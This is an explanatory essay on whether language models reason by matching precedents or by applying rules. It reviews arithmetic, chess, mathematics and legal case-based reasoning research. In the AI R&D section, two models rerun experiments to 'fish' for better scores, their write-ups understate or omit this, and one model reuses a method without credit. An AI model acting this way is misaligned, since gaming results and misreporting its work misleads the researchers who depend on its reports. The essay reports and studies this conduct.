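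With the instruction in place, the most common remaining error was overstating what the notes supported. For example, a model answered with a flat "no" when, according to the notes, many job sites prohibit bots. The stricter judge found some kind of unsupported addition in 17% of Haiku's answers on covered parts. In a system that relies on precedents, dropping a word like "many" can turn a rule with exceptions into an absolute one.

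The instruction may also work less well when the material points to a wrong answer. Mohammadi cites *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A smoking printer is closer to missing evidence, since the desk has nothing like it on file, while the clinic's second request is closer to misleading evidence, since the agent has a close precedent for sending the results.

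## Do trained language models match precedents or apply rules?

A clinic could also give the request about Ana's test results to a language model that has no store of past cases and answers from what it learned in training. If the model compares the request with similar ones it has seen, it may send the results because most of those requests ended that way. If it applies a rule about consent, its answer should depend only on consent.

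Matching precedents is hard to distinguish from applying rules, because almost any behavior counts as matching under some measure of similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respect, since any two things have countless properties in common. Suppose a clerk sends results only when the patient has agreed. We would predict the same decisions whether we described the clerk as applying a rule that requires consent or as copying the decision from the most similar past request, with similarity based only on consent.

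Pedro Domingos gave a mathematical version of this problem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce its errors on the training examples. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and answers with a weighted sum over them, in which more similar examples count for more. Domingos showed that if each adjustment is very small, the trained network's answer to a new input x has the form

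f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)

Here b is the answer the network would have given before training, xᵢ is a training example, and aᵢ depends on how wrong the network was about that example while it was learning. K measures similarity. Two inputs are similar if, over the course of training, changing the parameters to alter the answer to one would also have altered the answer to the other. (The aᵢ also vary with x, so the resemblance to an ordinary kernel machine is loose.)

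The formula applies both to a network that has learned to add perfectly and to one that has memorized a table of sums. At the printer desk, someone chose the weights before any calls came in, but training produces K. So knowing that a network is a matcher in this sense doesn't help predict where it will fail. To predict that, an experimenter has to fix the measure of similarity in advance, or remove examples and see what changes.

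### Holes in a table of sums

In 2024, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on addition but left out the block of sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. They treated two sums as close if their numbers were close. GPT-2 still did well near the edges of the missing block, where there were training examples close by, but failed toward the middle, which left a hole on a map of its accuracy. The hole disappeared when the block was half as wide. The same thing happened with other simple tasks, including addition in base 9 and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

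Training GPT-2 to write out its working changed which sums it failed on but did not eliminate the failures. To add 47 and 48, the model adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, and then needs 4 + 4 + 1. That last step comes up only when both numbers are in the forties, and all of those sums were in the block left out of training. The model failed on 47 + 48 but got 42 + 43 right, because 4 + 4 had appeared many times in the units column during training.

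Hu and colleagues recognize that every rule depends on some memorized facts, so they call reasoning rule-based if a finite set of basic facts is enough for the whole task and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover those facts. Column addition needs only the sums of single digits, with and without a carry, whereas a model that memorizes whole sums needs every pair of numbers. By this standard, the model that wrote out its working was close to having the rule but lacked one or two of the facts. Hu and colleagues still count this as a failure to generalize, since someone who knows that 4 + 4 is 8 and understands carrying does not need an example of 4 + 4 + 1. But lacking such a fact is a milder failure than needing an example of a nearby sum.

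Holding out a block of neighboring examples also reduced accuracy much less in a stronger model. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition and held out a block containing 18.5% of the sums. The model got 97.5% of the tested sums in that block right, compared with almost 100% when the held-out sums were scattered. They take the remaining errors as evidence of case-based reasoning, but a drop of about 2.5 points shows that the model depended only slightly on nearby examples.

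What a model had already learned could matter as much as its size. Llama-2-7B, also pretrained on a large amount of text, showed no hole on base-9 addition in ordinary digits, although its accuracy fell in some areas. When the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole came back. The arithmetic was the same, so whatever had prevented the hole depended on the familiar digits.

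Hu and colleagues then tried to teach the rule directly. They put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to quote each line before carrying it out. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Llama-2-7B, trained on far more examples, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when trained to write out its working without quoting the program. Most of the remaining errors came from carrying out a step incorrectly, such as dropping two digits from a list instead of one, rather than from choosing the wrong step.

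Further tests showed that reciting the program mattered most. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still recited each line, but performance fell sharply when the model stopped reciting. Whether a model matches precedents can therefore depend on its training. Different training on the same kind of sum led the model either to rely on nearby examples or to follow a procedure well beyond them.

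### The network that learned a clock

Other researchers have looked for rules inside trained networks. Hu and colleagues describe work from 2023 by Neel Nanda, Ziqian Zhong and others on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 is 11, because the count starts again after 59. Small networks trained on this task learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle. Adding the two angles gives the position of the answer, and going past the top of the circle takes care of the wrapping. The networks did this with trigonometric identities such as

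cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

where α and β are the angles for the two numbers. This is a general algorithm, and it gives the right answer for pairs of numbers that the network has never seen together.

Hu and colleagues replied by repeating Zhong's experiment with different held-out sums. Zhong had trained on a random 80% of the pairs. Hu and colleagues trained on about 92% but left out a square block in the middle, and holes appeared in all five networks they trained.

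The two results are compatible because a network inspected after successful training may be using an algorithm that it would not have learned if certain examples had been removed from its training data. Hu and colleagues reported the accuracy of their failed networks but not what those networks had learned, which may have been a partial version of the clock or something else.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to define a measure of similarity. A network of this kind receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 29 comes between 28 and 30, so the missing sums were not "nearby" to the network at the start of training. The block removed every pairing within one group of 17 numbers, and the failure may have more to do with those missing pairings than with distance.

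A sign of reasoning inside a model is also weaker evidence than an algorithm. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, showed that a single direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, perfectly separated math problems from factual questions on a standard measure. But a simple classifier using only the words in the prompts scored 0.991 out of 1 on the same measure. The direction may reflect the type of question, which does not show that the model answered the two types differently.

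### Which documents lie behind an answer

Retraining a large model with some of its data removed is usually too expensive. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how the probability of a model's answer would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. The estimate is based on how the probabilities of the document and the answer each change with the model's parameters.

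In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. One factual question asked for the world's tallest mountain and its height. The mathematical questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

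For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents below the top 500 that contained the result of a reasoning step, so the low figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

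The most influential documents for a mathematical question often showed how to solve that type of problem. For slope questions, they included program code and textbook formulas for calculating a slope. At least one such document ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents also tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same type, which would be surprising if the models were looking up calculations with similar numbers. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. They mostly found no such pattern, although some of the original pattern seemed to come from how the working was laid out.

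This is evidence of abstraction over numbers, but it doesn't show that a model can work out a procedure it has never seen, because the training data contained the procedures and the researchers chose question types that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

The study's main weakness is that it sampled only a small part of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that the documents they did find were clearly relevant. Their view that the models draw on a broad set of documents for mathematical questions fits less well with one result from the larger model, where influence was more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones. They allow that this could be noise.

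A procedure learned in one form may also fail to carry over to another. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, used planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. For example, a cook might boil eggs for 12 minutes while chopping vegetables for 10, then use both in a three-minute final step. The shortest possible time is 15 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps. They posed such problems in three forms that the same method can solve: plain English, a list of connections between steps, and computer code.

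Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters improved a great deal on the form they were trained on, but not reliably on the others. Training on the connection lists first and then on English worked better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way scored 78.2% on the English problems, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on English alone and 43.1% when the order was reversed. The connection lists had evidently taught the model something general, but it needed practice in English to use it. Xiao and colleagues' small models likewise had to learn how to use a worked solution. Lin and colleagues did not train larger models, because those already did fairly well on this task.

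### Chess positions nobody has played

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading models knows exactly what is in their training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got around this by using a game in which they could estimate how familiar a position was likely to be. They made three sets of 500 positions:

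- Opening positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side, none of which appeared in the database.
- Positions made by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most of these could hardly arise in a real game.

Each model had to suggest the best move. Strong moves may be harder to find in strange positions, so Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on how often a model suggested an illegal move. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should be slower in a strange position but no less able to follow them. The table gives the share of illegal moves.

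| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(The figures for the GPT models come from moves written as start and end squares, and the others from standard chess notation. For the GPT models, both notations gave the same pattern.)

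Every model did worst when the chess pieces were placed randomly. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed the rules in 97% of common openings but in only about a third of the random positions. This looks like a case-based system that has many cases from openings and few from other positions.

Much of the problem came from the rule that a player whose king is under attack, or in check, must deal with the attack at once. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but in only 0.4% of the openings. In one random position, GPT-3.5 tried to turn a pawn into a queen and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to take a piece with a knight, though White was in check. When there was no check, illegal moves still became more common as positions became less familiar, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4o's rate without check rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with randomly placed pieces.

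With more room to reason, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the first two sets, and its rate of illegal moves in the third fell by about four fifths. Nearly all its remaining errors were in positions with check, where it made an illegal move 21.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% in the other random positions. It wrote about five times as much for a random position as for an opening.

Pleiss and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding from the quality of the moves that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. More reasoning reduced the average loss per move by 77% in openings but only 65% in random positions, where GPT-5 still lost roughly the value of a knight or bishop per move, on average. However, some random positions may be harder for any player. Even for Leela Chess Zero, a program built for chess, average losses ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 hundredths of a pawn across sets of positions.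 But reasoning greatly reduced illegal moves, which Pleiss and colleagues consider better evidence than move quality.

The low reasoning settings matter most for the two newest models, because Pleiss and colleagues tested them only at those settings. Claude also had a limit on the length of its answers, which it reached in 200 of the 500 random positions. Without those positions, its rate of illegal moves was 54.3%, which is still high. These figures show that models answering almost immediately rely heavily on familiar positions, but they are weak evidence of what Claude or Gemini could do with more time to reason.

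The chess study also cannot separate unfamiliarity from other differences between positions, such as the number of checks. Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare but reachable positions with the same number of pieces and legal moves as familiar ones, which would be a fairer test.

### Games without instructions

Chess tests whether a model can apply known rules in a strange position. The games in ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 5 had to cope with a reversed control, come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules by trying things. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, which Pleiss and colleagues cite as evidence of limited generalization.

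Part of the difficulty came from the test setup, not from generalization. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. When testers let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was the same, so its lower score came largely from losing what it had already worked out.

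Both scores are far above the March results, and a model that could only replay moves from other games would probably not score this high. But these were the public games, so developers could study them and, by July, could have spent about four months preparing models for this type of task. The scores therefore suggest that models can work out the rules of some unfamiliar games, but are less informative about types of task that nobody has prepared them for. The games also respond to each action, so a model that starts from the wrong precedent soon gets evidence that it does not fit.

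### Problems nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics comes close to a held-out example, because its solution could not have been in the training data. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results in October on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.

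In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

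The Riemann hypothesis is a good answer to the objection that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI.

These results rule out the simplest version of the precedent-matching view, in which a model can only return a slightly altered copy of a stored solution. They don't settle how much the model relied on precedents for parts of the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended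 that work in another paper. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and also mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. Without a hint, most of Gick and Holyoak's subjects could not find a known method and see that it fit a problem that looked quite different. Case-based systems that chose cases by surface similarity also did this badly. If the model found the trick unaided, it was matching precedents at a level of abstraction that those systems rarely reached, and then adapting them under strict rules. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained a hint.

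Most attempts also failed. OpenAI's model produced a result for about 9% of the problems it received. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of problems before testing any model on it. Bloom selected 68 problems for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

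Low rates like these show that a famous success is a poor guide to a model's chance of solving a particular new problem. They do not show that models fall back on precedents, because human mathematicians had not solved the problems either. Mathematics also has an advantage over most fields, because a program can check each step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom required every solution in Lean, which does this and so exposes plausible analogies that do not quite work. CHEF's simulated kitchen exposed the soggy broccoli in a similar way, but it could catch only the failures its own rules covered.

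### Inventing a method that already exists

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on a more open-ended kind of novelty. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which models had to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

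Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of the model. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A proof checker would have rejected a false proof, but these scores were noisy enough to make a useless method look good. The reruns also raise the question of whether a model keeps to its intended goal when it runs out of ideas, which is separate from whether it has the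 skill.

Sol's reliance on existing methods is consistent with a system that returns to its nearest precedents when it has nothing better. But most human research also builds on existing methods, and this was one task with one target. The test also required a model to write the code, run the experiments and interpret noisy results, so it measured more than invention.

Owen and Bye could partly separate these by testing models that already had the precedent. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Both are newer models, so their results do not isolate the effect of knowing the paper. Giving Fable 5 the paper's text in its prompt comes closer to isolating that effect. Fable 5 still did not match the original result,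 so the missing precedent was not the only obstacle.

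## What happens when the precedent is itself a judgment about what is right?

If a stored court ruling is wrong, applying it again will not reveal the mistake, because people can compare it only with other rulings, written rules and their own sense of what is fair. By contrast, a technician can check a printer repair by printing a page, and a program can check each step of a proof.

Researchers in AI and law have worked with cases of this kind since the early 1980s. Courts in the Anglo-American tradition must decide similar cases similarly. But *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) points out that this standard does not define similarity, which can depend on a person's viewpoint and the outcome they want. The designer of the printer desk could choose one set of weights for everyone, but the two sides in a lawsuit would choose different ones.

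### Arguing from factors

HYPO, the program from Amherst, built arguments for both parties in trade secret disputes. It described cases along dimensions, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff had told about the secret. The more outsiders the plaintiff had told, the weaker the claim. For a new dispute, HYPO retrieved the best precedents for each side and generated a three-step argument in which one side cites a precedent, the other answers, and the first replies. It could also alter a real case to create a hypothetical one that exposed a weak point.

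Its successor CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases, used factors. A factor is a fact that is either present or absent and favors one side. In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken gives a small example with two precedents and a new dispute.

| Case | Favors the plaintiff | Favors the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
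| First precedent | Defendant deceived plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Second precedent | Defendant bribed an employee | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant |
| New dispute | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | Others could reverse-engineer the product; plaintiff told outsiders | Undecided |

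In CATO, a side can cite a precedent that ended the way it wants and shares with the new dispute at least one factor favoring that side. The plaintiff can cite the first precedent because both cases involve security measures. The defendant can then distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference that weakens the comparison. The new dispute involves no deception, unlike the first precedent, and it involves a product that others could reverse-engineer. The defendant can also cite the second precedent, because both plaintiffs disclosed their information to outsiders. The plaintiff can reply that in that case there were no security measures and the information was available elsewhere.

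The bribe is also a difference between the new dispute and the first precedent, but it strengthens the plaintiff's claim, so the defendant gains nothing by mentioning it. A weighted similarity score would count it as one more mismatch, but CATO's method accounts for which side each difference helps.

Prakken notes that neither program calculated a winner and that both instead generated the kind of debate good lawyers might have. Rissland and colleagues, who include one of CATO's builders, report a controlled experiment in which CATO taught the basic skills of arguing from cases as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. This suggests that CATO's arguments were good enough to learn from, but the experiment did not test whether a program could use them to reach the right decision.

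### Ethics programs that left the decision to people

Bruce McLaren applied similar methods to ethics. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one pair, a young lawyer named Victor must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of transaction his client needs, and a children's baseball coach named Terry discovers halfway through the season that the team's star player is three months too old.

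Truth-Teller first matched the reasons in the two cases. Fairness gave both men a reason to speak up, and both had something to gain by keeping quiet. The program then looked for features that made a reason stronger or weaker. Fairness counted for more in Victor's case because clients place great trust in their lawyers. But Terry would be setting an example for children, and his reasons for honesty were all unselfish, whereas Victor might partly want his client's goodwill. The program presented both arguments without choosing between them. When it compared Victor with a man whom a murderer asks for a neighbor's address, it reported that the dilemmas were hard to compare because only one put a life at risk.

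Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons from 1 to 10. The average scores for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context were between 6.1 and 6.3. Two texts by human writers averaged between 7.7 and 8.2, although two of the program's texts scored higher than one of them on every measure. The comparison with people is very rough because there were only two human texts, about different pairs of cases.

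McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. Given a new problem, it retrieved relevant past cases and principles from a professional code. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that nobody can define such principles precisely enough to apply them by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and these links help show what the principle means. SIROCCO stored these links, and using them improved its predictions of which principles and cases were relevant.

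According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), both programs avoided moral judgments, and SIROCCO offered information to help the user decide. These systems therefore provide evidence about finding and comparing moral precedents, but very little about what happens when a machine acts on them.

### When a past decision binds

Lawyers also treat some precedents as binding on courts. In 2011 John Horty proposed a formal rule for this, known as the result model. Under this model, a past decision for one side binds any new case that is at least as strong for that side.

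Let W be the factors that favored the winner in the precedent and L the factors that favored the loser. Let W′ and L′ be the factors in the new case that favor those same sides. The precedent requires the same decision if

W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In other words, the new case must keep every factor that helped the winner and add none that helps the loser.

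Neither precedent in the table binds the new dispute. The first involved deception, which is absent here, and the information in the new dispute could be reverse engineered. The second doesn't bind because the new plaintiff has security measures and the information is not available elsewhere. Under this rule the court may decide either way.

A single precedent settles few cases. Suppose there are five possible factors for each side, each present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible disputes. A precedent with two factors on each side binds a dispute only if both of the plaintiff's factors are present. The plaintiff's other three can be present or absent, which allows 2³ = 8 combinations. The defendant can have both, one or neither of the two factors from the precedent, but no others, which allows 2² = 4. The precedent therefore settles 8 × 4 = 32 disputes, about 3% of the total.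 With ten possible factors for each side, the same precedent would settle only about 0.1%.

Surprising decisions settle more disputes than easy ones. If a plaintiff wins with one factor against all five of the defendant's, the decision settles 2⁴ × 2⁵ = 512 disputes, or half of all possible ones. If a plaintiff wins with all five factors and nothing on the other side, the decision settles only disputes with exactly the same factors. These counts treat every combination as equally important, although some will be much more common than others. Still, a large collection of routine decisions may settle very few unusual disputes.

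The rule is more cautious than copying the nearest case. A decision to send a patient's results when the patient had consented does not bind the decision on a request without consent, however similar the two cases are otherwise, because the new request lacks a factor that favored sending.

A court can make a decision apply to more disputes by giving its reasons. Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon developed this idea, called the reason model, in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). Suppose the court in the first precedent had said that the deception alone outweighed both of the defendant's factors. The precedent would then also cover disputes without security measures, so it would settle 2⁴ × 2² = 64 disputes instead of 32.

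Someone still has to decide what the factors are. Bench-Capon's *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* cites a finding that precedent binds some cases when they are described with both broad and detailed factors but not with detailed factors alone, and that the reverse also happens. Precedents can also conflict. In Prakken's version of the reason model, a single contradiction in the case base makes both decisions mandatory in every new case, so the precedents give no guidance until someone resolves it.

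Prakken adds that these models do not address how to argue for an outcome when no precedent binds. One approach is to ask what purpose the old decisions served. Rissland and colleagues describe work by Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor that infers from past cases which values took priority, then decides new cases to fit those priorities as well as possible. This could cover more cases than matching factors does, but it depends on inferring the right values, and several sets of values may fit the same decisions.

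### Using cases to guide AI systems

Developers often guide language models with general principles. In constitutional AI, for example, they use a written list of principles to train the model. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding a collection of example questions with judgments about how an AI system should respond to them.

The method begins with realistic questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should include. Experts identify the facts that affect which kind of response is appropriate, such as whether any players are minors. A language model then writes versions of the question that vary one of these facts. Members of the public rate the appropriateness and possible harm of five kinds of response, including a refusal, a general answer and a specific answer.

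Feng and colleagues collected 33 starting questions about law and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. Varying one fact at a time is a sensible design because it can produce similar cases that need different responses, and routine records often lack such cases.

The main argument for using cases is that principles leave too many questions unanswered. Two principles can conflict, and communities with different values may interpret the same principle differently. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) adds that there is no general agreement on which ethical theory is best. For a similar reason, Chen, Arkin and colleagues designed a robot that uses cases drawn from several theories (*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*). Cases can help here because people who disagree about theory may still agree about a particular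 case.

A repository also stays outside the model, so people can inspect it, correct it and use it with a different model. Feng and colleagues hope people will use it alongside principles, not instead of them, and adjust principles and judgments about cases in light of each other. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium.

The proposal did not include a test of whether a repository changes how a model behaves. Two of its co-authors, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, tested a related method called case law grounding, in which people or models decide new cases with the help of retrieved past decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that, in most of the communities studied, precedents brought decisions closer to the correct answers than high-level rules did. This directly supports the proposal, but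 Chen and Zhang's study took the recorded outcomes as given, so it does not show what happens when some of them are wrong.

One objection to governing AI by cases is that the cases may not cover every question. Feng and colleagues expect some new questions to have no close precedent and plan to add them to the repository, but the system still has to answer each one the first time it comes up.

A much older objection is that reasoning from cases is easy to manipulate. Casuistry, the tradition of settling moral questions by comparing particular cases, lost favor partly because of this criticism. HYPO lends the objection some support, since it could build an argument for either side from the same collection of cases. Horty's rule would prevent some of this, but only in cases that a precedent binds.

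The judgments themselves may also be poor guides. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a case makes a weak precedent if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm view about it. When people have firm views but disagree, an average rating would hide the differences in values that the repository is meant to respect.

An experiment with court cases suggests that extracting rules from cases before using them may help. In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, Blass and Forbus tested programs on 100 Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. A program that reasoned by direct analogy got 17 right with its first answer, while one that turned groups of similar cases into rules got 47 right.

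This comparison favors the rules somewhat, because the rule program assumed there was no liability whenever none of its rules applied. It was right in 24 of the 29 cases where nobody was liable but only 23 of the 71 where someone was. The analogy program also got 46 cases right when it could make up to six attempts and check each against the real outcome, so much of its difficulty was in finding the right analogy on the first try. But both programs learned from past decisions, so the result supports combining rules with cases, not writing rules without them.

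### Changing the verdict but not the facts

Yao and colleagues tested whether a model would follow a wrong verdict in its store by changing the recorded verdicts and the facts of past cases separately. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty, as short lists of criteria. They then wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four attempts, so that all were close calls for that model.

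In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rental runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work, but excludes minor inconveniences. Each request has three near-copies whose facts call for approval and three whose facts call for denial. In one approval case, the rental has no hot water during a winter stay. In one denial case, the hot water runs out because the guests left the tap running for an hour.

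Each prompt with precedents gave DeepSeek three near-copies of one kind, all marked as approved, all marked as denied, or all without verdicts. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the hot-water refund in three of six attempts. It never approved the refund when the three weaker claims were marked as denied, and always approved it when the same claims were marked as approved. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rate across all 65 requests, which was 51.5% without precedents.

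| Verdict recorded for the past cases | Their facts call for approval | Their facts call for denial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the verdicts from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approvals by an average of 39.1 points, with increases of 33.6 in the first column and 44.6 in the second. Approvals rose for all nine policies.

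A court could reasonably follow some of these altered verdicts. If Airbnb had refunded guests who used up the hot water themselves, a guest who had done nothing wrong would have a stronger claim, and Horty's rule would require a refund. But the researchers had told the models to apply the written criteria, which had not changed. In the shortened form that Yao and colleagues quote, DeepSeek's stated reason for approving the refund cites the policy's rule on amenities but not the past approvals. Someone who checked only that reason could not have told that the precedents had affected the decision.

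Three annotators who did not know the intended verdicts also judged a sample of the requests using only the policies. Without precedents, DeepSeek agreed with the annotators' consensus at a baseline rate. That rate rose by 20.5 points when it saw precedents whose recorded verdicts matched the consensus, and fell by 18.6 points when the verdicts contradicted it.

Warnings only partly reduced the verdicts' effect on DeepSeek. In a separate run, the verdicts changed its approvals by 39.0 points without a warning, by 21.8 when it was told that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, and by 29.1 when it was told not to rely on past decisions. In a test with invented policies, the effect was 55.1 points without reasoning and still 37.5 when DeepSeek reasoned before answering.

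The verdicts mattered much less when the precedents were less similar. The researchers replaced each request's near-copies with those of another randomly chosen request under the same policy. Changing these verdicts raised approvals by 6.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 14.0, so the researchers did not count this as a detected effect.

In practice, though, a search looks for the most similar cases available. When a keyword search chose three cases from a store of 780, reversing every stored verdict moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points toward the reversed verdicts. The shift was still 15.6 points when the researchers removed a request's near-copies from the store.

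### Larger models and the effect of the facts

Yao and colleagues repeated the main test with three Claude and three GPT models, and added a second set of near-copies that differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. In the next table, the verdict columns give the change in approvals when recorded denials became approvals. The facts columns give the change in approvals when past cases that called for approval replaced cases that called for denial, with no verdicts shown. All figures are percentage points, and parentheses mark effects that were not statistically detectable.

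| Model | Verdicts, first set | Verdicts, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
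| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded verdicts. The largest Claude and GPT models, Opus and Sol, showed no positive effect on average, and Sol moved slightly away from the verdicts in the second set. An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In the second set, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

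The facts of the past cases influenced all six Claude and GPT models, including those that did not follow the verdicts. Unexpectedly, seeing past cases that deserved approval made the models less likely to approve the new request. Having only ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience compared with a rental that had no water at all.

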